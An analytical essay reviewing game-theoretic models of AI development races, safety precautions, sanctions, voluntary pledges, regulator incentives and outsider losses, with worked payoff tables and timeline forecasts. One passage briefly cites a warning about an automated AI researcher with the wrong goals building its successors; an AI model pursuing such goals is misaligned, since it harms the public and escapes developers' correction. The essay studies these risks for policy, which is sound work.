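| Detection probability | Safe work pays the group more above | Conditional safety prevails above | Unconditional safety prevails above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
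| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Any risk |
| 0.75 | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk |

In a project with a setback risk of 0.1, precautions spread if inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds. Each developer then earns 1 unit a round, although each would earn 1.35 if nobody took precautions. Without inspections, unsafe work spreads and each earns 1.8. If inspectors catch three-quarters of unsafe rounds, everyone is safe and again earns 1, but the dilemma disappears only because inspections have made unsafe work less profitable. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring in the reversed dilemma zone. They find that at intermediate setback risks, less monitoring makes unsafe work more common and raises average payoffs but doesn't completely remove the dilemma.

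This part of the argument does not depend on the gap in the formulas. Once the detection probability passes about 0.17, developers that always take precautions prevail at some levels of risk where the group would earn more without precautions. The inspections themselves then cause the excess caution, and relaxing them is a natural remedy if nobody outside the industry could be hurt.

Han and colleagues find that monitoring does help when the setback risk is high, and that payoffs are then highest at an intermediate level of monitoring. They also find that if customers permanently abandon a developer after one unsafe round is discovered, the result in a long race is the same as if inspectors caught every unsafe round.

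### The advice about sprints and marathons

In their article for The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts drew on these findings and advised governments to start by regulating the races due to end soonest. They called short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons", and argued that regulating marathons was less urgent and could keep them from reaching their potential.

The paper doesn't support using time to the prize as the only criterion, because a short race needs regulation only if it falls in the dilemma zone. The article also reports that competitors who ignored safety always won the quick races. In the paper, careless developers do finish first, but when the setback risk is high enough, they lose so much to accidents that others stop copying them.

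The advice works better as a way to set priorities when a regulator knows nothing about the risk. If every setback risk from 0 to 1 were equally likely, and careless developers were 1.5 times as fast, 44% of short races would benefit from a safety rule, 33% would suffer from it and 22% would not change. Regulating long races would achieve much less, since conditionally safe developers already prevail wherever precautions are worthwhile. So it is reasonable to inspect short races first, but regulating all of them would help in fewer than half of cases. Most real projects probably also have a low setback risk, where the model's case against rules is strongest.

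A further problem is the article's wording, which tells regulators to find out how long races "are likely to last" and to apply rules according to the expected timescale. A reader would naturally take this to mean months and years. The ten-year race for the $50 billion market described earlier would then count as a marathon and the race for the $1 billion contract as a sprint, which is the opposite of how the model classifies them.

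### Three cases

Suppose two start-ups are developing software that proposes new medicines, and each is tempted to skip some of the checks for toxic side effects. They expect to need eight years, and they share $20 million a year from pilot contracts. If the first to finish will own the patent on a medicine worth $2 billion, the prize comes to $250 million a year, far more than the pilot contracts bring in, and the race counts as short. If they instead share $300 million a year from subscriptions and compete for a final contract worth $400 million, the prize is only $50 million a year, and the race counts as long. The software, the danger to patients and the eight years are the same in both versions, so the classification depends on how the companies expect to be paid. A safety regulator might not think to ask about that.

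Anthropic, the frontier laboratory that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended version put third-quarter revenue at roughly $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). At that rate, the company would take in about $136 billion over two years. If "much larger" means ten times, a race with two years left would count as short only if the prize exceeded about $1.4 trillion, and that threshold would be higher once rivals' income is included.

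However, revenue may be the wrong measure, because developers in the model have no costs except precautions, so the round benefit is closer to profit. Another report quoted by Tsai gives the company's operating profit in the first half as $1.6 billion by its own adjusted accounting, about a tenth of its revenue. If the round benefit is measured by profit, a prize of roughly $140 billion would be enough to make the race short.

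The size of the prize is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and says that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, the loser gives up its present business as well as the prize, which makes the race look short despite the revenue. Mowshowitz also estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company would be unlikely to commit so much unless it expected far more income than it has now. But that income could come from steady growth in sales rather than from winning a prize, in which case the race is long or is not a race in the model's sense.

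The race model does not combine races, so it can treat general AI only as the prize in a single race. Forecasters increasingly describe a sequence of steps towards general AI. The AI Futures Project, for example, distinguishes an AI that can replace a company's programmers, one that can replace its researchers, and one that matches the best human experts at virtually everything. The later steps may depend on different things from the earlier ones. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that many sceptics expect the last step to wait for data from fields outside AI research, which an automated AI researcher could not simply produce.

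A long race can become a short one when it is linked to another. A race of 1,000 rounds with a prize of 1,000 units and a round benefit of 4 is long on its own, because the prize is worth only 1 unit a round. But if the winner enters a second race with a 60% chance of a 100,000-unit prize, and the loser enters with a 40% chance, winning the first race is worth another 20,000 units. The total is then 21 units a round, which makes the first race short. A regulator that examined the first product by itself would put it in the wrong category.

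The danger can also carry over from one race to the next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn against using an automated researcher with the wrong goals to build its successors. The developer would take the shortcut in one race, but most of the damage would occur in the next. The model, however, counts every setback in the race in which the developer skipped precautions.

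### Whether a regulator can know the length in advance

Company accounts show the round benefit, at least roughly. The prize and the time needed to reach it have to be forecast, and forecasts of the time have been changing quickly. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published regular estimates of when there will be an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The figures below are from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

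| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The largest revision came in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because AI was helping with the research. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, that pace had a chance of under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They all now expected an AI able to replace a company's best researchers to arrive in 2027, unless development was deliberately slowed. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

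Others think the group has moved too far. Tadepalli argues that evidence about the automation of AI research is of little use in predicting how soon AI will surpass experts in other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that when growth is exponential, a small change in acceleration can shift the date a lot. However, recent forecasts have mostly erred by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts, the public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had all expected slower progress. A regulator relying on them would have overestimated how long races had left to run.

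Han and colleagues reply that a regulator needs to know only whether a race is short or long, not exactly when it will end. This is enough for many races. If the prize is 100 times the income that developers will share over four years, it is 400 times the income they will share over one, so the race counts as short whether it lasts one year or four. The revisions from January to August moved Kokotajlo's date by about two years, which would reclassify only a race that was already near the middle.

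The reply is weaker when a single forecast covers a wide range of dates. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that automated programmers would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that they would arrive after October 2070. The later date was more than 50 times as far away as the earlier one. In the example with no detection, races of 1,000 and 50,000 rounds lie on opposite sides of the point where the dilemma reverses. Under the model, a setback risk of 0.45 would justify restraint in the shorter race and encouragement in the longer one.

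Faster progress can also make a race longer by the model's measure, because it tends to raise income before the finish. AI Futures Project observed in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold each year. If the time left in a race falls from four years to two while yearly income rises tenfold, developers will collect five times as much on the way to the prize. Unless the prize has grown too, the race is then five times as long by that measure.

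The regulator's decisions also affect the time to the prize. In their August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A rule that slows every developer tenfold makes the race ten times as long if income per round stays the same. In the example, such a rule would lengthen a race from 1,000 rounds, where the dilemma zone is wide, to 10,000, where it has almost closed.

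## Which kind of rule the models recommend

A rule could help in a race in the dilemma zone, but regulators would still have to decide what the rule should do and which developers it should bind. Han and various co-authors have extended the race model to compare sanctions, rewards, voluntary pledges and rules for a few influential developers. Later models add the regulators who enforce the rules and the users who decide whether to trust the product.

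### Sanctions and rewards

Losing a round's income hardly matters in a short race, so an effective penalty has to slow a developer's progress toward the prize. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let developers slow down or speed up their rivals. A developer might slow a careless rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it, and might reward a careful one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action takes effort, so it also slows the developer that takes it.

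A sanctioning developer always takes precautions. Once a rival has skipped them, the sanctioner cuts the rival's speed from the next round on and loses some speed itself. Suppose both lose the same amount, d. As long as d is smaller than s, the unsafe rival still wins, but it needs more rounds, so the prize is worth less to it per round. In a race of many rounds, the paper's payoffs make the sanctioning strategy risk-dominant over unsafe development when

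p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2d).

The preprint's formula differs because it multiplies by the number of rounds where it should divide. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the correct formula gives these results.

| Speed each side loses | Unsafe developer's speed | Sanctioner's speed | Sanctioning prevails above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0 | Below 0 | 0.33 |

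In the last row, the sanction stops the unsafe rival completely, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. An unsafe developer can then win a prize only against another unsafe developer, and a sanctioner can win only against another safe developer. Comparing the two strategies therefore gives the same answer as comparing an all-unsafe industry with an all-safe one. At a setback risk of 0.6, a sanctioner earns 51 units a round against another sanctioner and loses 1 against an unsafe developer. An unsafe developer earns about 31 against another unsafe developer and nothing against a sanctioner.

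This result requires developers to sacrifice their own chances in order to stop a rival. It is also unstable, because while everyone is developing safely, developers that never sanction anybody earn as much as those that would. The ones that never sanction can therefore become common by chance, and unsafe development then returns. Han and colleagues find that the population cycles between the three strategies.

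Sanctions do harm when they slow the developer that imposes them only a little. If a sanction lowers the sanctioner's speed by 0.3 and the rival's by 1, the sanctioner moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5. The sanctioner then wins the whole prize, worth about 70 units a round, so it has the advantage at any setback risk. Safe development can therefore become common even at a risk of 0.2, well inside the innovation zone, where safe development leaves developers worse off.

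Rewards work differently. A rewarding developer takes precautions and speeds up any rival that does the same. Two of them both give and receive help, and their strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe development when

p_r > 1 − (1 + speed gained − speed lost)/(3s).

Help doesn't change the threshold if it slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient. In one of the paper's examples, help adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, which lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44.

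Developers that reward others never last, because a careful developer that accepts help and gives none moves faster than its helper and wins the prize. In the dilemma zone, they still help development shift from unsafe to safe. In the innovation zone, the safe developers that replace them soon give way to unsafe ones, so rewards do not suppress risk-taking there. Sanctions usually reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except where helping sets the helper back a lot but benefits the recipient far more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when regulators can tell early that it is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

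The case for rewards has a weakness in the example above. Two helpful developers move at a speed of 2.5, faster than two unsafe ones, and would earn more at any setback risk. Unsafe development is therefore no longer the best outcome in the innovation zone, and returning to it is a loss.

The case for sanctions depends on developers knowing which rivals have skipped precautions and slowing only those rivals. Han and colleagues note that a company might also attack a competitor just to get ahead, but they leave this out. A regulator that relied on competitors' reports would have to expect some of them to be false.

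### Pledges in place of blanket rules

A regulator that cannot tell which zone a race is in may apply sanctions where they do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests penalizing only developers that break a promise. Before the race, each developer decides whether to pledge to take precautions in every round. An agreement exists only if both pledge, and it slightly lowers each developer's payoff in every round. If one breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside body, such as the European Union, slows the offender down. A developer that never pledged can skip precautions without penalty.

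The model has five strategies:

- pledge, keep the pledge and penalize a rival that breaks it;
- pledge and keep the pledge, but never penalize anyone;
- pledge and then skip precautions;
- refuse to pledge and skip precautions;
- refuse to pledge but take precautions anyway.

Developers using either of the first two strategies skip precautions when their rival refuses to pledge. An unsafe developer that refuses to pledge can therefore outpace only those rivals that take precautions without a pledge. At a setback risk of 0.6, it earns about 61 units a round against them and about 31 against everyone else. A developer that pledges and enforces also earns 31 against an unsafe refuser, but about 51 against its own kind, so pledging spreads. At a risk of 0.2, two developers that refuse earn about 61 each and two that pledge earn 51, so pledging dies out and there is nobody to penalize. If the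 agreement costs very little, pledging starts to spread at a risk of 1 − 1/s, exactly where precautions begin to benefit the group. The regulator does not have to estimate the risk, because the developers' own choices determine whether the pledge takes hold.

In simulations with a speed advantage of 1.5, developers that refuse to pledge and skip precautions dominate the innovation zone. Those that pledge and enforce the pledge dominate the lower part of the dilemma zone, and those that take precautions without a pledge dominate at higher risks. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares enforced pledges with a penalty for all unsafe work. Both reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but only the blanket penalty also suppresses it in the innovation zone.

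The penalty for breaking a pledge has to slow the offender more than the enforcer. If it slows both equally, cheats and enforcers earn about the same at a setback risk of 0.6, and some cheats survive in the simulations. If an outside body imposes the penalty, enforcement doesn't slow the developers, but a weak penalty still leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

The scheme depends most on careful developers being willing to drop their precautions when a rival won't sign. If they stayed careful, the refuser would beat them as in the original race, and the threshold would return to 0.78. A maker of hospital software could hardly announce that it will stop testing if a competitor won't promise to test, because that would frighten its customers and expose it to lawsuits.

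Letting companies refuse to sign a pledge is also acceptable only if developers bear most of the losses themselves. If patients or bystanders bear them, a company can refuse to sign and leave others with the danger. Pledges could therefore replace a blanket rule in an industry whose failures mainly hurt its own members, provided that everyone can see who has signed and someone can catch and slow down companies that break their pledges.

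### Rules for a few well-connected developers

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other and to copy it. But some real companies compete in a dozen markets and others in one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to 1,024 developers on networks, where linked developers race against each other and may copy each other. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

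On a square grid, where everyone has four competitors, the results are almost the same as in the original model. They change a great deal on scale-free networks, where most developers have few competitors and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Unsafe development becomes rarer at almost all combinations of speed advantage and setback risk in short races, and the range in which rules are needed shrinks but does not disappear. The effect is stronger when a developer's competitors also tend to compete with one another.

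The payoffs from the main example suggest why. In this model, a developer's success is its total payoff from all its races. Consider a hub with 50 competitors at a setback risk of 0.6. If all of them are safe, the hub earns 2,550 units a round by being safe too. It could earn 3,025 by skipping precautions, but its competitors, which are in only a few races each, would see that large total and copy it. Once they had all skipped precautions too, the hub would earn 1,530, less than if it had stayed safe.

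The finding depends on comparing developers by their total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links, scale-free networks behave almost like the grid. Inequality therefore reduces the need for rules if companies imitate the biggest earner, but makes little difference if they imitate whoever earns most per market, as an investor comparing profit margins might prefer.

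Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested whether a regulator could concentrate on a few developers. They made the best-connected ones permanently safe, one after another, and watched how the rest responded.

| Race | Setback risk | What pays the group best | Effect of making hubs permanently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | Safe development | Safety rises sharply, then levels off |
| Short | 0.1 | Unsafe development | Unsafe work declines much more gradually |
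| Long | 0.3 | Safe development | One hub usually makes everyone safe |
| Long | 0.1 | Unsafe development | Risk-taking that would pay the group quickly disappears |

In short races, strict rules for the hubs are a reasonable choice when the risk is uncertain, because they help a lot in the dilemma zone and do less damage in the innovation zone. In the long race, where the single hub is 0.1% of the population, the same rules can easily suppress risk-taking that would benefit developers.

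*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for data protection. If companies imitate successful peers, good practice becomes the norm once enough of them comply, and a regulator reaches that threshold fastest by starting with the most visible companies.

But a regulator that targets hubs would have to act early. The simulations start with a random mixture of safe and unsafe developers, so a safe hub has some safe competitors from the beginning. If all 50 of its competitors were already unsafe, the hub in the example would earn only about 90 units from its 50 races. A small competitor that raced against the hub and two unsafe developers would earn about 120 units and have no reason to copy the hub. The regulator would also need to know who competes with whom and who copies whom, and Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that the real network is uncertain.

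### Why enforcers need a reason to enforce

These recommendations all assume that somebody enforces the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and treats regulators as players who copy whichever regulators are doing best. Users choose whether to adopt a product, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. A regulator receives funding whenever users adopt the product, whether or not it enforces the rules. Enforcement costs money, so regulators that do nothing always end up with more, and the others copy them. Developers then stop taking precautions, however severe the official penalty. Users adopt the unsafe product only if it does them more good than harm.

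This description fits private audit firms better than public agencies, which have legal duties and fixed budgets. But *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models government regulators and finds that they too stop acting once enforcement becomes expensive enough. They are more willing to act if they benefit directly from regulating or if failing to regulate damages their reputation.

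In one of the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, paying regulators for each offender they catch produces a cycle of safe and unsafe development if all users adopt the product. Enforcement costs 0.5 units and catching an offender brings in 1.5, so regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from taking precautions only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Enforcement therefore makes developers careful, regulators stop looking because there are too few offenders to catch, and unsafe work returns.

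*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds the same weakness in a version of the race model with private regulators. The government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire a licensed regulator to show that they meet them. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and companies see its decision before choosing how careful to be. Good testing deters unsafe work, which leaves fewer offenders to catch, so a regulator paid only for catching them earns less. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe work that they should have found.

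Suppose the government pays a regulator 2 units for each company it supervises, and good testing costs 1. A good regulator whose companies all behave makes 1 unit under this recommended scheme, but would lose 1 if it were paid only for catching companies that misbehave. A careless regulator saves the cost of testing and keeps the 2 units unless the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers fewer than half of these failures, a careless regulator earns more than a good one. The scheme therefore still needs a government that can examine AI systems itself, as Bova and colleagues accept. They also warn that generous payments can discourage risk-taking when the danger is low, and would accept this drawback only if outsiders stood to lose a great deal.

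A government could look for careless regulators by planting faults. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites a result by Rahman that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. The government might send a regulator a system with a known defect and withhold payment if the regulator approves it.

Raising fines for developers is a poor substitute for motivating inspectors. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 unit and brings in 10 if it finds a violation. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 10% of developers are breaking the rules, so violations settle at about 10%. If the fine doubles, half as many inspections are enough to deter developers, but the share of violators stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* finds this "paradox of penalties" in its own game between an auditor and the party it audits. The paper notes that researchers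 have disputed whether the paradox still holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

### Users who check for themselves

Alalawi and colleagues also consider users who adopt a product only if its regulator has a good reputation. In this case, a regulator that does nothing loses its funding, which is worth 4 units in the simulations. If enforcement costs 0.5 units, the regulator gains by enforcing even when all developers are already safe, as long as more than one in eight users is willing to adopt. The cycle stops, and safe products with widespread adoption become the usual outcome.

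If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding it protects, regulators again give up on enforcing the rules. Being selective can then leave users worse off, because they turn down unsafe products that would still have been useful. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments lower the cost by building up their own testing capacity or subsidizing promising evaluators.

The remedy assumes that users learn each regulator's record accurately and for free. Few people who use a chatbot could name the organization that tested it, let alone say how good the tests are. The model also leaves out most of the race between companies and the possibility that a company moves to a country with more lenient rules. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the three roles.

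*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who find out about developers for themselves. Each user can deal with the same developer ten times and pays for every check on its work. The paper treats trust as checking less often. Some users never check, others check every time and leave after one unsafe round, and a third group starts checking only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds.

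In the main simulations, a safe developer earns 3.5 units a round from a user who adopts its product. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who leaves after the first round. If every user is willing to start with the product, unsafe development earns more than safe development only when more than about 89% of users have stopped checking. A minority of users who keep checking can therefore protect everyone, but each user would rather leave the checking to others.

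The outcome depends on the price of a check. When checks are very cheap, all developers become safe. At a price of 0.5 units, developers alternate between safe and unsafe work, and at 1 unit they end up making unsafe products that nobody uses. If users and developers learn from their own experience instead of copying others, safety persists at 1 unit and collapses at 2, although more frequent experimentation keeps 56% of developers safe at 2 units. Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking cheap, for instance by requiring standard documentation and accessible audits.

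They also find that safe development with universal adoption is stable if the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the cost of precautions. But the penalty in their model is automatic, so they assume the enforcement that Alalawi and colleagues found hard to sustain. They also assume that a check reveals unsafe work immediately. A user may notice that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but is unlikely to detect a fault that causes one serious accident in a million uses.

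In *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), the auditor is part of the AI system. Users choose between an assistant that seeks their approval and one that first estimates how much a request would harm the community, then grants, changes or refuses it. The second assistant is less obliging, but users may switch to it as they hear about the harm the first one has done. Once its adoption passes a critical level, the second assistant almost always replaces the first completely.

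If the audit weighs harms wrongly, the community can end up worse off and unable to go back. The model also assumes that people recognize in hindsight when an assistant has failed them, and that they tell one another. The community cannot go back partly because Lewis-Sandy sets up the model so that once all users have the same assistant, nobody ever tries the other. In the race model, developers occasionally experiment at random, so no strategy is permanent. A regulator that adopts an audit standard could likewise keep a few alternatives in use for comparison.

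## Whose losses the models count

Suppose a driverless taxi company skips its safety tests and one of its cars drives into a bus queue. The company may lose its licence and everything it has invested. Its rivals may also lose their investments if the city then bans all driverless taxis. The people in the queue lose the most, although they had no part in the race.

In the race model, Han and colleagues count the first company's loss and, in an appendix, its rivals' losses. They leave out the people in the queue because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Models that count different losses can lead to opposite advice about the same project.

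### Adding the people outside the race

A small extension of the race model shows how much outsiders' losses matter. It is only an illustration and is not part of Han and colleagues' analysis. Suppose outsiders lose k times a safe developer's share of the prize in a disaster. In the main example that share is 5,000 units, so k = 9 means a loss of 45,000 units.

As before, two safe developers each earn B/2W a round, and two unsafe ones each keep (1 − p_r) × sB/2W. Each unsafe developer now also has a probability p_r of causing the outside loss, and because the race is shorter, that loss too is s times as large per round. Safe development is therefore better for society when

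B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W − p_r × k × sB/2W,

which simplifies to

p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + k).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundaries are as follows.

| Outside loss (k) | Safe development is better for society above | Safe development spreads unaided above | Part of the innovation zone that joins the dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | None |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.033 | 0.78 | 90% |
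| 99 | 0.0033 | 0.78 | 99% |

The upper boundary does not move because developers copy whoever earns most, and outsiders' losses do not reduce anyone's earnings. At a setback risk of 0.2 and k = 9, each developer still gains about 10 units a round when all skip precautions, but each causes outsiders to lose 135. The project with a 5% setback risk, which was deep inside the innovation zone, moves into the dilemma zone once k exceeds about 5.7.

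Outsiders can also benefit from speed, as patients do when a new medicine arrives a third sooner, so counting only outsiders' losses would exaggerate the case for rules. If each successful developer brings the public m times a safe developer's share of the prize, the k in the formula becomes k/(1 + m). With k = 9 and m = 2, the boundary rises from 0.033 to 0.083. A regulator therefore needs to compare the harm from a failure with all the good a success would do.

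A government could make developers count outsiders' losses by requiring them to pay compensation. If they paid in full, the upper boundary would become (3 − 1/s)/(3 + 2k). With k = 9, safe development would spread unaided above a setback risk of 0.11 instead of 0.78, and most of the dilemma zone would disappear. But in the race model, a developer that suffers a setback loses everything, so it could not pay. Compensation would work only if developers had to buy insurance or set money aside before the race.

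Victims also have to show who harmed them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The owner of a crashed taxi is easy to identify, but if hiring software slightly lowers the chances of a million applicants, few of them will ever know, and the developer may never pay for the damage.

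### Disasters that ruin every competitor

For short races, the race model's boundaries stay the same when competitors share the loss, because a careful developer that has fallen behind has no prize to lose.

The result depends on how the dangers combine. Suppose instead that each careless developer creates a separate danger, and that either disaster ruins both. Two careless developers then keep their earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². In the example, the boundaries would move from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.18 and 0.71. The dilemma zone would widen because each developer ignores the danger it adds for the other.

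*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which all teams share the losses from a disaster. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets nothing.

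A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of that reduction divided by μ. Winning is worth more to the team than losing, by e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it would now win with a more dangerous AI. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), and teams take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if teams take full precautions.

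Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's skill. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1.

| What teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
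| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Information about skill raises the danger because it helps teams see when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for its weakness. If skill is public, the strongest team takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind.

Adding teams usually raises the danger as well. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that race only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. Reducing enmity always lowers the danger. In the race with five teams, μ = 2 and no knowledge, halving enmity lowers the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%.

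The race model and the model by Armstrong and colleagues differ on which races are worst. In the race model, the dilemma zone is widest when skipping precautions saves the least time, while in the Armstrong model, danger falls as risk-taking becomes less important than skill. They differ because competitors in the race model are identical, so the slightest advantage decides the race. When competitors differ in skill, a small advantage rarely changes who wins, so there is less reason to give up safety for it. A regulator should therefore worry more about a race between evenly matched companies than about one with a clear leader, even if shortcuts save the same amount of time in both.

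### A prize and a shared danger

A developer in this kind of race has two reasons to hurry. Speed improves its chance of winning, and the developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University tries to work out how much each contributes.

The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The monthly danger rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower gives the laboratories more time to learn, but also more months with dangerous models. A catastrophe at any laboratory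 wipes out all three.

A laboratory that arrives one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. The prize is half of the total value at stake, and the laboratories keep the other half whoever wins.

Each laboratory then decides whether one more month of delay is worth its cost. The benefit is the resulting fall in total danger, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The cost depends on who else slows down:

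- Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody loses ground. The only cost is having to wait for the money, so a month is worth taking if it lowers the danger by 0.25 percentage points.
- A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the danger from its own work. Even with no advantage from arriving early, it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points.
- If arriving early also improves its odds of the prize, it needs another 7.5 points, or about 8.3 in all.

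With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a fraction π of the total value, and odds that change by a factor of e^κ for each month of lead, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

The next table shows the resulting pace of development.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
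| Each decides alone, but early arrival brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the top row are assumptions, while those in the other two rows are predictions. Gan starts from a race of 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe and calculates how much the prize must depend on speed to make laboratories go that fast. The 69 months are also longer than most governments would accept. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best such rule would lower the probability of catastrophe only to 47%.

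The contest for the prize and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger from their own work multiply each other's effects, so whichever one Gan removes first explains most of the difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger from its own work, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The contest's share also falls when the catastrophe is less likely.

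| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Sharing the prize among the laboratories would weaken the contest between them, while making each one liable for the whole danger would lead it to count the part it now ignores. On Gan's averages, the contest matters more at a probability of 75% and the ignored danger matters more at 25%, so a regulator would have to estimate the risk before choosing the better remedy.

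The available estimates are judgments. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed a cap on each company's monthly risk. The model also needs a figure for how much protection safety research provides, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured.

For some inputs, the calculation breaks down because no contest, however strong or weak, would lead the laboratories to put half of their computing power into capability research. This happens in four cases:

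- the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed;
- the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%;
- a year's pause for safety research would still leave that probability above about 49%, where the main version assumes 40%;
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and the rest from training stronger ones.

The first two cases are quite plausible. Gan cites forecasts that put the median length of the period at 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is between 5% and 10%. The surveys did not cover a race at full speed, for which the risk should be higher. The laboratories would not necessarily slow down when the calculation breaks down. In a period of 9 or 12 months with the same contest, they would race even harder and put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

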